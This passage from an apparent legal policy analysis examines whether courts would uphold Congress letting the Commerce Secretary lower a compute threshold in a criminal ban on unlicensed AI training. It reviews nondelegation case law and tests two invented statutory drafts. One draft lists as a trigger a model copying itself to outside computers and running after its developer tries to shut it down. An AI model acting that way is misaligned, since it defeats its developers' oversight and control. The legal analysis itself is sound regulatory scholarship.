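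Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, answered that the Court had rewritten the law. The statute requires the FCC to "consider" how essential and how widely used a service is, and the agency had maintained for decades that a service need not meet every criterion. He also thought the growth in spending showed how little the criteria restrained anyone. Payments from the fund rose from $2.29 billion in 1998 to $8.59 billion in 2024, nearly doubling after adjustment for inflation. Kagan replied that some programs had barely started in 1998, and that since 1999 the amount charged to carriers had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars.

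Gorsuch replied that a number matters for political reasons. He argued that Congress would never pass an absurd cap, such as $5 trillion, because every member would have to explain to voters why they had supported it. He added that the tariff in *Hampton* had numerical limits, because Congress had set the starting rate and the President could move it by no more than half. The majority said that the outcome in *Hampton* had not depended on those limits. The Constitution therefore does not require a numerical range, but including one would make a delegation easier to defend before the three dissenters.

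In a footnote, the majority declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, because the challengers had made no separate argument about them. Gorsuch took this as a sign that the Court could find no way to save those provisions, though the footnote is weak support for that inference. He did not apply his own test from *Gundy*, because the challengers had said they could win under the intelligible principle test. He did call for a return to "other guides, beyond the intelligible principle test", but *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies* (Howe and Shemtob, 2025) notes that he did not explore them in any depth. The Court has therefore never formally rejected the *Gundy* dissent, but the Chief Justice, who joined it in 2019, has since joined an opinion that treats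 the intelligible principle test as settled.

The challengers also objected that a private company prepares the financial projections behind the rate. The Court allowed this because the FCC reviews the figures, can revise them and makes the final decision. An agency setting a compute threshold could presumably rely on the same terms on an outside group's estimates of algorithmic efficiency.

### Justice Kavanaugh's concurrence

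Kavanaugh joined the majority in full and wrote separately to explain why he accepted the existing test. Congress has given Presidents discretion since 1789, and a President who carries out a law usually has to make some policy choices. A stricter test could let judges interfere too much with that work.

Kavanaugh also thought that other doctrines had made broad delegations less worrying. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges now decide for themselves how much power Congress granted. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. Kavanaugh would not apply that doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where he thinks Congress usually means to give the President broad discretion.

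His one serious reservation was about independent agencies, whose heads the President can't remove at will. Voters can hold a President responsible for what an ordinary department does, but no elected official is responsible for what an independent agency does. He suggested that a stricter nondelegation test might apply to independent agencies, perhaps one that required Congress to approve their rules. He tended to think that the FCC was not independent in this sense, because no statute protects its commissioners from removal. He would be more likely to uphold a law that let a department such as Commerce revise the threshold than one that gave that power to a new independent commission.

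### The 2026 tariff case

In February 2026 the Supreme Court considered tariffs again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed the tariffs under an emergency statute that lets the President "regulate … importation". The Court ruled, effectively 6–3, that the statute did not authorize tariffs, as Reason (2026) reported. Because Congress had not granted the power, the Court could decide the case without changing the test for whether a grant is valid.

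The Justices disagreed about how to reach that result. Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined those sections of his opinion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Gorsuch also wrote a 46-page concurrence, which bases the doctrine on the constitutional rule that only Congress legislates, according to Amar's *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Commentators disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the decision confines the doctrine to cases where the executive claims a new and transformative power.

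The major questions doctrine can't replace a nondelegation test, however. It helps a court decide whether Congress granted a power, and Congress can settle that with one sentence letting the agency change the threshold. Gorsuch made this point in the FCC case, writing that when Congress gives up its power "clearly and unmistakably", no rule of interpretation can stop it. A court would then have to decide whether Congress had given the agency adequate guidance.

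Thomas, dissenting in the tariff case, suggested that nondelegation is as much a matter of due process as of Congress's exclusive power to legislate, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026). Due process protects people from losing their liberty without proper legal authority, so on this view courts might need to scrutinize a law that can send someone to prison more closely than a tariff.

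## Whether crimes need more specific guidance

*Touby* left open whether Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when people can go to prison for breaking the agency's rules. If Congress drafts a compute crime loosely, the answer could determine whether a conviction is upheld.

### Sheep in a forest reserve

Opponents of a stricter rule rely most on *United States v. Grimaud* (1911). In 1897 Congress told the Secretary of the Interior to make rules protecting the public forests from destruction, and made any violation punishable by a fine of up to $500 or up to a year in prison. The job later passed to the Secretary of Agriculture, who banned grazing in forest reserves without a permit. The government then prosecuted people for grazing sheep without one, although Congress had not mentioned sheep, grazing or permits.

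In *Grimaud*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the Secretary had created the crime. The *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), in which Justice Department lawyers Sauer, Duva and Lee relied on the case, sets out the Court's reasoning. Each forest had its own conditions, and adapting the rules to them was administrative work. The Secretary could make rules only to regulate the use of the forests and preserve them, and Congress had fixed the punishment itself. The Court added that criminal penalties do not raise an agency's rules "from an administrative to a legislative character".

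On this view, a power is legislative if it leaves too much for the official to decide, and the penalty doesn't change how much is left to decide. An agency choosing between 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations must make the same judgment about risk whether a developer who ignores the threshold faces a fine or a prison sentence. People who want a stricter rule can accept this, but they argue that Congress should have to decide more of the question itself when someone's liberty depends on the answer.

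A compute crime would also differ from the crime in *Grimaud* because the forests in that case belonged to the United States. The Court reasoned that the public used them under an implied licence, which Congress could let an official restrict. A company that trains a model on its own chips in its own building isn't using government property.

### A missing taillight

The recent case, *USA v. Pheasant* (Miller, 2025), began on the Friday night of Memorial Day weekend in 2021. Rangers from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), an agency of the Interior Department, were patrolling Moon Rocks, an area of federal land north of Reno, Nevada. They signalled to a group of motorcyclists riding without lights to stop. According to the rangers, one rider, Gregory Pheasant, refused, and when they chased him he spun the rear wheel of his dirt bike, throwing rocks and dirt at them, and shouted abuse. They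 said he got away a second time before a ranger stopped him by putting a baton through the spokes of his wheel.

A grand jury indicted Pheasant for assaulting a federal officer, resisting a citation or arrest, and riding at night without a taillight. The Secretary of the Interior issued the taillight regulation under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976, which requires the Secretary to make regulations "necessary to implement" the Act "with respect to the management, use, and protection of the public lands". Anyone who knowingly and willfully violates one of these regulations can get up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

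The trial judge dismissed all three charges. The indictment described the assault and the resistance too vaguely. The judge also objected to the delegation, because the judge thought the Act gave the Secretary "unfettered legislative authority" over almost anything people do on public land, with no guidance on when to make a rule. The government appealed only the dismissal of the taillight charge.

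In February 2025 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously reversed the dismissal. Judge Miller, writing for the panel, found guidance in the rest of the Act. The Secretary must manage the land for "multiple use", balancing recreation, grazing, timber, minerals, wildlife and other values, and for "sustained yield", keeping renewable resources productive indefinitely. The Secretary must also prevent unnecessary damage. Miller combined these duties into one principle, that the Secretary must plan for the long term and realize the land's value sustainably. He compared this to the guidance in *Grimaud*, and the panel held that it "easily satisfies" the intelligible principle test.

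Pheasant had also asked for a stricter test because he could go to prison. Miller gave three reasons for refusing:

- Congress had created the offence by making it a crime to violate the regulations. Pheasant's own phrase, a "delegation of criminal lawmaking power", was therefore somewhat imprecise.
- The nondelegation doctrine protects liberty by keeping legislative power in Congress. A rule does not involve more legislative power because the penalty for breaking it is harsher.
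- The Supreme Court had routinely applied the ordinary test to regulations with criminal penalties, including wartime price controls.

The panel concluded that the intelligible principle test applies in criminal cases too. According to one of the judges who later disagreed, no appeals court had settled the question before. The Second, Third, Fourth and Fifth Circuits had often upheld or discussed a criminal delegation under both the intelligible principle test and a stricter one, without deciding which applied.

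Miller's first reason depends on how little Congress may write and still count as having created a crime. If Congress passed a one-line statute making it a felony to disobey the Secretary of Commerce, it would have created an offence and set a penalty, but nobody could learn from it what was forbidden. Miller would presumably strike that law down for lack of an intelligible principle. So writing the penalty clause does not settle how much guidance Congress must provide.

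### The criminal act and its object

Pheasant asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on October 31, 2025, and its order, *USA v. Pheasant* (2025), includes dissents by Judges Bumatay and VanDyke.

Bumatay would require Congress to define both the actus reus and the penalty in the statute. The land act sets a penalty but doesn't describe any forbidden act. A rider would have to search the regulations to find out that riding without a taillight is a crime.

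The argument starts from the Constitution's special treatment of criminal law, which includes a ban on retroactive laws, the right to a jury, and the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts also read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor and are quicker to strike down vague ones. Bumatay thinks it would be odd if the rule about who may write the law were the only safeguard that was no stricter when a defendant faces prison. James Madison similarly wrote in 1800 that the details of a criminal law "should leave as little as possible to the discretion" of those who apply it.

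Early federal crimes mostly fit this view. Congress specified what people must not do and sometimes left an official to identify the things they must not do it to. Bumatay calls these things the "object" of the crime:

| Law | Act that Congress defined | What it left to an official |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp law of 1797 | Forging an official stamp | The design of the stamps |
| Naval timber law of 1817 | Cutting timber on reserved land | Which land to reserve |
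| Modern border-crossing law | Entering the country outside the approved times and places | The times and places |

A 1793 law has the same form as the example offence. It banned trade with Native American tribes without a licence, and executive officials issued the licences. Bumatay accepts it because the officials could only grant exceptions to a ban that Congress had written, whereas a threshold order that lowered the number would extend the ban. But Bumatay also accepts the Supreme Court's 1944 decision in *Yakus v. United States*, which upheld convictions for selling goods above a maximum price, although wartime administrators chose the goods and set the prices. A developer's case would be harder to win before Bumatay than Pheasant's, because an agency that revises a number inside an offence looks more like those administrators than like an official deciding from scratch that taillights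 are compulsory.

The historical evidence is weaker than Bumatay suggests. Two of the main precedents, from 1812 and 1820, contain firm statements that the legislature must define crimes. But an essay on Notice & Comment that makes much the same argument as Bumatay concedes that those cases were about whether federal courts could invent crimes, so they didn't test what Congress could delegate to an executive official. Congress seldom delegated the power to define crimes in that period, but there were few federal crimes then, so this doesn't prove that Congress thought it couldn't. The Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which Congress re-enacted in 1789, let territorial governors and judges adopt criminal laws. Bumatay treats it as an exception because it was temporary, applied only in the territories, and let those officials copy only laws that a state had already passed.

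It can also be hard to tell an act from its object. Suppose Congress made it a crime to "operate a vehicle on public land without the safety equipment that the Secretary requires". Congress would have defined the act, and a taillight would be just one of its objects. The Secretary would have almost as much power over dirt bikes as before. Bumatay's rule would still require Congress to mention vehicles and its members to vote on whether unsafe driving deserves prison. But the more broadly Congress describes the act, the less the rule restrains the agency.

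Judge VanDyke's dissent focuses instead on how tightly the statute limits the agency, and proposes a three-part "meaningful constraint" test for criminal delegations. Much of the dissent deals with the precedents that Miller relied on. *Grimaud* can't be an example of the intelligible principle test, because the Court decided it 17 years before *J. W. Hampton* made that test standard. The Court had described the Secretary's job as filling up details, which sounds like a stricter requirement. And if *Grimaud* had settled the matter in 1911, the Court would hardly have written in *Touby*, 80 years later, that its cases were unclear. By contrast, the Court has explicitly held that the ordinary test applies to taxes.

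VanDyke's reading of *Touby* seems right, but it doesn't settle whether crimes need more specific guidance, so the dissent has to argue for a stricter test from first principles.

The main principle is that a conviction does more than restrict someone's conduct. VanDyke quotes Neil Gorsuch, who wrote as an appeals court judge in 2015 that criminal laws carry "the stigma of the community's collective condemnation". If so, that is a reason for the community's elected representatives to decide which conduct deserves that stigma. The law professor Brenner Fissell develops a similar argument in *When Agencies Make Criminal Law* (2020).

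Andrew Hessick and Carissa Byrne Hessick argue in *Nondelegation and Criminal Law* (2021) that courts should restrict criminal delegations more than other delegations. They rely on the same special protections as Bumatay, such as the rule that courts can't create federal crimes. VanDyke cites them for the more modest point that the Supreme Court's decisions in this area are "confused and conflicting".

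Daniel Richman's *Federal Criminal Law, Congressional Delegation, and Enforcement Discretion* (1999) describes how Congress often writes broad criminal statutes and leaves prosecutors to decide which violations matter. Congress therefore delegates much of its power over crime even when no agency writes a rule. Developers can at least check a published compute threshold in advance, which they can't do with a prosecutor's private judgment. A strict rule against letting agencies set the details of crimes could backfire if Congress responded by writing vaguer statutes.

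Support for a stricter rule doesn't follow the usual political lines. In 1967, Justice Brennan, a leading liberal, wanted closer scrutiny of criminal delegations. When Pheasant went to the Supreme Court, libertarian groups, a coalition of states led by Idaho, and federal public defenders filed briefs supporting him.

### The government's answer

The government first chose not to respond to Pheasant's petition. On March 23, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for a response, according to the docket, *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). That request suggests that at least one Justice was interested. The government filed its brief in May.

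Sauer and colleagues argued in their brief that an agency's decision can affect who is guilty of a crime without creating the crime. The Department of Homeland Security chooses the ports where people may lawfully enter the country, and someone who enters elsewhere commits a crime. The DEA adds drugs to the schedules, and dealers go to prison for selling them. In each case Congress made the violation a crime and set the punishment. They took their test from *Loving v. United States* (1996), which accepts such regulations if they stay within the field the statute covers.

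These examples support a compute crime more than they support the taillight rule. Congress itself banned unauthorized entry and drug dealing, so even Bumatay accepts the border law. The land act has no comparable ban, so the brief had to rely on *Grimaud* instead.

The brief also correctly pointed out that the Court had kept using the ordinary test in criminal cases after *Touby*, but the brief's two examples are not very strong. *Loving* concerned the death penalty in military trials, where the President has constitutional powers of his own. In *Gundy*, only four Justices joined the opinion that applied the test, and they first read the statute as leaving the Attorney General little discretion.

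Finally, the government said the Supreme Court had reason enough to turn the case down because Pheasant had not yet stood trial on the taillight charge. If a jury acquitted him, the constitutional question would disappear, and if it convicted him, he could bring the question back to the Court later.

### The Supreme Court's refusal

On December 7, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and only Justice Gorsuch recorded a dissent. In his opinion, excerpted in Reason, he called the case "a small one" that raises a significant question about how much freedom the President, or a Cabinet member he effectively controls, should have to decide what is a federal crime.

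Gorsuch first noted that it was hard to say which law Pheasant had broken. The government could not point to an act of Congress against riding without a taillight, so it had to combine the general duty to manage the land, the penalty for violating regulations, and a regulation the Secretary wrote. He added that *Touby* had left open whether criminal cases require a more demanding test.

He then doubted that anyone could use the land act to check the Secretary's work. The Secretary has to balance recreation, timber, mining and wildlife. According to Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026), Gorsuch asked who could say whether a taillight rule falls within "a mandate as unbounded as that". This is a serious problem for the panel's decision even under the ordinary test, which requires that courts and the public be able to tell whether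 an agency has followed its instructions. A taillight rule has some connection to safe recreation, but so does a speed limit, a helmet rule or a ban on riding. Miller's principle of sustainable long-term management does little to help a judge choose among them.

Gorsuch's other concern was that the President and his subordinates decide both what is forbidden and when to prosecute and whom. In *Touby*, the Court had rejected an argument that the Constitution requires Congress to split those jobs between executive departments. That ruling doesn't defeat his objection, because he wants Congress to make the crime and the executive branch only to enforce it.

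The refusal doesn't mean that the Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit, and it leaves *Touby*'s open question unresolved. Four of the nine Justices must vote to hear a case, so the order shows only that fewer than four did. The Justices don't have to give reasons or reveal their votes. Some may have wanted to wait until after a trial, as the government suggested. Others may have thought that a case about a taillight was a poor choice for a major ruling, or that the public-land issue would complicate it.

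The other Justices' silence is still some evidence of where they stand. Jonathan Adler, writing for Reason, thought it suggested less interest in enforcing the nondelegation doctrine than some people hope. Thomas and Alito had joined Gorsuch's dissent in the phone-subsidy case only 18 months earlier, but neither publicly joined him here. A developer planning to rely on a stricter test would have reason to worry, though nobody outside the Court knows how either of them voted.

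The refusal also leaves the panel's decision in force, so federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, must now apply the ordinary test to criminal delegations. Judges elsewhere don't have to follow the decision. The Constitution requires the government to try a crime in the state where the defendant committed it, so the standard could depend on where a developer trained the model. *Pheasant* would govern a prosecution over a training run in Nevada, but a developer prosecuted over a run at xAI's site in Memphis, which is in the Sixth Circuit, could still argue for a stricter rule.

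### State courts and drug schedules

The federal nondelegation doctrine limits Congress, while state constitutions govern what state legislatures may delegate. State courts have disagreed about whether an official may add drugs to a criminal schedule, even though most states base their drug laws on the same model act.

In *State v. Rodriguez* (1980), the Louisiana Supreme Court held that the legislature could not let a state health official add drugs to the list of controlled substances, because defining felonies was the legislature's job. In *People v. Turmon* (1983), the Michigan Supreme Court upheld a similar power held by the state's Board of Pharmacy, finding that the legislature had given the board adequate criteria.

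The Louisiana decision is closer to a ban on delegating the content of a felony than to a requirement for better guidance. Under that approach, a state agency could not lower a compute threshold in a criminal statute however carefully the legislature instructed it, whereas under Michigan's it could if the legislature wrote good criteria. A state that wanted its own version of the example offence would therefore need to check its courts' decisions on drug scheduling before copying a federal design.

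## Testing an agency-set compute threshold against the case law

If lawmakers want an agency to revise the number in the example offence, they have to write a clause granting that power, and a court's verdict will depend heavily on the wording. Here are two invented clauses. Draft A gives the agency almost no guidance:

> The Secretary of Commerce may change the number of operations in this section as appropriate.

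Draft B copies the structure of temporary drug scheduling:

> The Secretary of Commerce may lower the number of operations in this section only after finding that a model trained with fewer operations can (1) guide a person without scientific training through making a weapon of mass destruction, (2) break into and disable the control systems of a power grid, water supply or hospital, or (3) copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. The Secretary must consider capability test results, the compute used to train each tested model, the measured rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and the harmless work that a lower number would bring under this section. The new number must be no lower than needed to cover models with one of these capabilities. The Secretary must publish the proposed number and the evidence for it 30 days before issuing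 the order, and must consider any comments from the Secretary of Energy.

Under Draft B, the Secretary of Energy, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, can comment on an order but cannot veto it. The health department has the same role in temporary scheduling. Draft B covers only reductions in the threshold, which are the orders that developers would challenge.

| Test | Draft A | Draft B |
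|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Uncertain; probably passes if the rest of the statute states a purpose | Passes |
| *Touby*'s restrictions | Meets one at most | Meets all except the emergency finding |
| The *Gundy* dissent's categories | Fails | Uncertain; stronger on the finding than on the choice of number |
| Congress must define the actus reus | Probably passes | Probably passes |

### The intelligible principle test

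The word "appropriate" would not by itself invalidate Draft A. When the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word Congress uses to leave an agency some flexibility. But judges can also find limits in the word. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to consider cost before deciding to regulate power plants under a law that let it do so if "appropriate and necessary."

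The meaning of "appropriate" in Draft A depends largely on the rest of the statute. If the opening section declares that Congress wants to license models capable of causing a catastrophe, a court could read "appropriate" to mean appropriate for covering those models. Draft A would then resemble the law, upheld by the Court, that lets an agency license broadcasters in the "public interest".

But if the statute contained only the example offence and Draft A, the Secretary could lower the number to protect the public, or to protect established developers from start-ups, and a judge would have no basis for rejecting either reason. The Secretary wouldn't know whether Congress expected the number to rise or fall. The hot oil law that the Court struck down in 1935 had much the same defect. A court might well strike down Draft A too, even under a test that the government almost always passes.

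Draft B easily passes. Congress has named the dangers, and a court can compare the Secretary's evidence with the list.

### *Touby*'s list of restrictions

Draft A includes none of the restrictions that the Court relied on in *Touby*. Other federal law would supply one, because agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and take comments before making it final. But the Secretary could still choose any threshold after considering the comments.

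*Touby* would therefore do little to help the government defend Draft A. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld temporary scheduling because the statute "meaningfully constrains" the Attorney General's discretion to define criminal conduct, and Draft A barely constrains the Secretary. But *Touby* doesn't show that Draft A is unconstitutional either. The Court left open whether Congress must give that much guidance when it lets an agency define criminal conduct, and the Ninth Circuit's answer in *Pheasant* binds only courts in that circuit.

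Draft B has the required evidence, the 30-day notice, the outside expertise and the specific findings, but it lacks a finding that the order is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard. That may not matter much, because permanent scheduling doesn't require an emergency either and courts have consistently upheld it. But a good defence lawyer would point out that Draft B has the lighter procedure of temporary scheduling without the emergency that justified it or the expiry date that reassured some lower courts.

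### The *Gundy* dissent's categories

Justice Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* would let Congress leave three kinds of work to officials: filling in the details of a law, finding the facts that trigger a rule, and tasks that are not legislative.

Draft A does not fit any of these. The number determines whether the crime covers a handful of rich companies or every university with a computing cluster, so it is more than a detail, even though Congress has already banned unlicensed training and set the punishment. Draft A also doesn't require the Secretary to find any fact before changing the number. And a ban on training models inside the United States has little to do with the President's own powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces.

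Justice Thomas's recent view of delegation would not help the draft either. In the 2026 tariff case, he distinguished core legislative powers from others that Congress may delegate without limit, such as raising armies and regulating foreign commerce. Reason (2026) objects that the Constitution lists all these powers together as legislative, and quotes Gorsuch making the same point. Even under Thomas's view, a domestic crime punishable by prison would be hard to classify as foreign commerce.

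Under Draft B, the agency's task looks much more like fact-finding. Suppose evaluators show that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can disable a power grid's control systems. Congress has already decided that this capability justifies a lower threshold, much as it decided in advance what would trigger the embargo during the Napoleonic Wars.

But the Secretary still has to choose the new number. The test result alone supports a figure just below 2 × 10^25. If the Secretary wants the order to stay useful for two years, the number has to be lower to allow for better algorithms, and how much lower depends on the yearly efficiency factor g. The figure is about 2.2 × 10^24 at g = 3 and about 5.6 × 10^23 at g = 6. A judge using Gorsuch's test could accept the finding about the power grid and still regard the choice between those figures as policy. If the number is too high, the law misses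 dangerous models, and if it is too low, harmless work needs a licence. An evaluator can't measure how much of one to accept in order to avoid the other.

The drug statute's "imminent hazard" test has a similar weakness. By contrast, experts can at least try to test by experiment whether a model can disable a power grid, so Draft B's trigger may be more factual than the one the Court upheld in *Touby*.

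### Who defines the prohibited act

In *Pheasant*, Judge Bumatay demanded that Congress define the actus reus and the penalty in the statute itself. Both drafts keep three elements in the statute: training a model, exceeding a threshold number of operations, and having no licence. The agency changes only the number, much as wartime officials set maximum prices in *Yakus*, a decision Bumatay accepts.

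Draft A therefore does better on this test than on any other. This is a little odd given how much power it grants, but Bumatay's rule depends more on who describes the act than on how tightly the description confines the agency. Judge VanDyke's separate demand for a "meaningful constraint" would probably defeat Draft A.

One can also reasonably argue that both drafts fail Bumatay's own rule. Forging an official stamp, one of his examples of an act that Congress defined, is wrong whatever the stamp looks like, whereas training an AI model is ordinary, lawful work until it crosses the agency's threshold. If the Secretary set the threshold at 10^18 under Draft A, a single H100 chip could exceed it in about 42 minutes at 40% utilisation, and almost any serious training would need a licence. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress had named an activity and left the Secretary to define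 the crime. Draft B is less vulnerable because the Secretary could not choose 10^18 without evidence that such a small run could produce one of the listed capabilities.

### How far the drug analogy holds

The drug schedules and the example offence divide the work between Congress and officials in the same way. In both, the new entry is exact, so a chemist can look up whether a substance is on the schedule and a developer can compare a planned run with the current compute threshold.

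However, a threshold order reaches further than the DEA's listing of Euphoria, which covered one named substance with no accepted medical use. An order lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^25 would cover every training run between those figures, whether the developer was building a cyberweapon or a model for translating medical records. The DEA also had to make its findings about Euphoria itself, whereas the Secretary would make a finding about some models trained with a given amount of compute and apply it to all models trained with that amount, even though their capabilities can differ greatly.

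This breadth has one advantage for liberty. An official who dislikes a particular company can't name it in a threshold order, and an unreasonably low number would annoy many developers at once. But if one company were known to be planning a 9 × 10^25 run while its rivals all stayed below 5 × 10^25, the Secretary could still pick a number that affected only that company.

A threshold order also depends more on prediction than temporary scheduling does, which relies on a record of actual abuse. Draft B is meant to reduce that dependence by requiring a present-tense finding that a model "can" do something. If courts read that to require an existing model, the Secretary could not act until somebody had built a dangerous one. If they let the Secretary infer the capability from efficiency trends, the order would still rest on a forecast, and estimates of g range from 1 to 60.

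Under Draft A, the Secretary would have to use ordinary rulemaking, which would make prediction hard to avoid. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier 2023) reports agency estimates ranging from six months to more than four years for a rule, with an internal average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation, though minor updates might go faster. At g = 3, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in 1.5 years, so a threshold based only on the evidence available when rulemaking began would be badly out of date by the time the rule was final.

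Drug law sometimes relies on prediction too, as when the DEA's 2018 fentanyl order covered many chemicals that nobody had studied. But the more a drug order relies on prediction, the less it resembles the order in *Touby*.

Export law offers a precedent closer in subject matter. According to *Legal Considerations*, US export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to revise the number repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measurement itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best". The executive branch has therefore changed a computing threshold for a whole industry before. This is weak support for an order that newly exposes domestic developers to prison,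 because those revisions mostly allowed more exports and the threshold applied to the speed of a finished machine.

### Price ceilings and air quality

Officials set numerical limits for whole industries, backed by criminal penalties, decades before *Touby*. The Emergency Price Control Act, which Congress passed in January 1942 to restrain wartime inflation, let a Price Administrator set maximum prices that were "generally fair and equitable" and served the Act's purposes. Albert Yakus and Benjamin Rottenberg were convicted of selling wholesale cuts of beef above the maximum, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in *Yakus v. United States* (1944).

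*Yakus* is a good answer to the objection that a threshold order affects everyone in an industry. A price ceiling does too, and a seller who exceeded it could be guilty even if the beef was good. Setting the ceiling also involved economic judgment about what would happen to costs and supply. The Court didn't require Congress to choose the prices itself, as long as people could tell whether the Administrator had followed Congress's instructions.

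Draft A would still fall short of the statute in *Yakus*. Congress had stated its purposes for price controls and told the Administrator to give due consideration, so far as practicable, to the prices that prevailed in the first half of October 1941. He also had to publish a statement of the considerations behind each regulation. Justice Owen Roberts dissented because he thought these instructions set no real limit, and he would presumably have been harsher about "as appropriate". The Act was also a temporary wartime measure, and judges who want to limit *Yakus* can point to that, although the Court's reasoning did not depend on the war.

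*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) answers the objection about forecasting. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. When the EPA tightened its ozone standard in 1997, scientists had not identified a completely safe level of ozone. Any standard above zero therefore left some risk, and the agency had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

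The federal appeals court in Washington thought the EPA had found no principle for making that choice and could have picked almost any figure between zero and the concentrations in London's deadly fogs. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to supply a formula for how much harm is too much. He cited *Touby* as an example, because Congress had not told the Attorney General how hazardous a drug had to be, or how imminent the hazard, before scheduling it.

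This helps Draft B a great deal. Its requirement that the number be "no lower than is needed" is modelled on the Court's reading of "requisite", and the Secretary would face similar scientific uncertainty. Under *Whitman*, disagreement about g doesn't make the delegation invalid, though a court could still throw out an order whose estimate had no reasonable support.

*Whitman* is a limited precedent here because nobody in it was facing prison. An air quality standard first obliges states to make plans for cleaning their air, and a factory owner normally learns what to do from a later, more specific rule. A threshold order would directly become part of the definition of a crime. *Yakus* involved prison sentences and *Whitman* involved scientific uncertainty, but neither case involved both. A judge who believes that criminal delegations need extra care could therefore follow both decisions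 and still hesitate to uphold a vague compute clause.

### More power requires more guidance

Drafters also have a warning in *Whitman*, where Scalia wrote that an agency's permissible discretion narrows as its power grows. *Legal Considerations* applies this to AI by separating minor technical definitions from those key to a scheme affecting the whole economy.

It is unclear which description fits the threshold. At chip prices where a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, a run of 10^23 costs about $140,000, which an ordinary company or a university department could afford. By changing only the exponent, from 26 to 23, the Secretary would therefore extend the rule from a few giant companies to a large part of the technology sector.

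The government should gain little by arguing that the Secretary made only a modest change under Draft A, say to 8 × 10^25. In a nondelegation case, a court looks at the power Congress granted, and an official's restraint doesn't cure a statute that grants too much. *Whitman* rejected the related idea that an agency could save an invalid delegation by adopting its own limits. Draft A lets the Secretary set the threshold at 10^18 or lower, and "as appropriate" is very little guidance for a power of that size.

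Draft B's guidance better fits the power it grants. The Secretary could in theory lower the number just as far, but only with evidence that models trained with so little compute are dangerous. If a $140,000 run could produce a model that disables hospitals, Congress would probably want the crime to cover such runs. The guidance's weak point is the instruction to consider harmless work that the new number would cover. It doesn't say how much harmless work is too much, so the Secretary would have to decide how to weigh that work against the danger.

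### Major questions when Congress grants the power expressly

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in 2022, in a case about carbon emissions from power plants. The doctrine requires clear authority, and it usually becomes an obstacle when an agency claims a large new power based on old or general statutory wording. The Court has held, for example, that permission to "waive or modify" student loan rules did not let the Secretary of Education cancel $430 billion of debt.

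A compute threshold could easily count as a major question because companies spend so much on AI. But Drafts A and B both expressly let the Secretary change the number. Van Arsdale and Frazier describe a similar clause in the federal pesticide law, which defines a "pest" to include any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. They expect an agency to run into problems under the major questions doctrine if it defines frontier AI without authority from Congress. Neither draft would require the Secretary to do that.

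Some risk remains because a court could accept that Congress granted a power and still dispute how far it extends. In the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc., et al. v. Trump* (2026), Gorsuch described Cahaba, an Alabama town with express power to license the sale of liquor. The town charged $1,000 for a licence and jailed James Burnett, who had sold liquor without one and not paid the fine. In 1857 an Alabama court sided with Burnett because the fee was so high that it amounted to a ban, and the town's charter had not expressly granted a power to ban.

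A developer could make the same argument against a drastic order under Draft A. The developer would say that Congress let the Secretary change the number but did not mean to let the Secretary require a licence for almost all AI training in the country. This argument is weaker under Draft B because Congress has stated the conditions for lowering the number, however low it goes.

The tariff case also shows what limits Chief Justice Roberts expects when Congress deliberately grants great power. Congress had usually capped the tariffs a President could impose, limited their duration or required an investigation first. One statute allowed a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days. Trump claimed the power to set any rate for any length of time. He raised one set of tariffs on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and then to 125% the next day. Draft A would limit the Secretary's number no more than Trump's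 reading limited tariffs, although ordinary rulemaking would slow changes.

Judges disagree about how explicit the statute's words must be. Gorsuch treats clear authorisation as a requirement that protects Congress's lawmaking power. Justice Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a statute sensibly in context, and is wary of courts blocking a power that Congress may constitutionally grant. In the tariff case she asked, "[W]ho are we to get in the way?", as quoted by the legal site Lawfare. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, there are strong signs that most of the Court, and possibly everyone except Gorsuch, prefers Barrett's approach. If so, an express clause in a statute written specifically to license AI training should nearly always be clear enough.

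The wording matters more if the agency wants to change what it measures. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing statute that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. In the example, the department uses a compute threshold for ten years, then switches to a capability test because a new kind of system needs very little training compute. A sceptical court might hold that "technical conditions" did not clearly authorise the switch. Neither Draft A nor Draft B would permit this switch, because both let the Secretary change only the number of operations.

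### Major questions when an agency uses an older power

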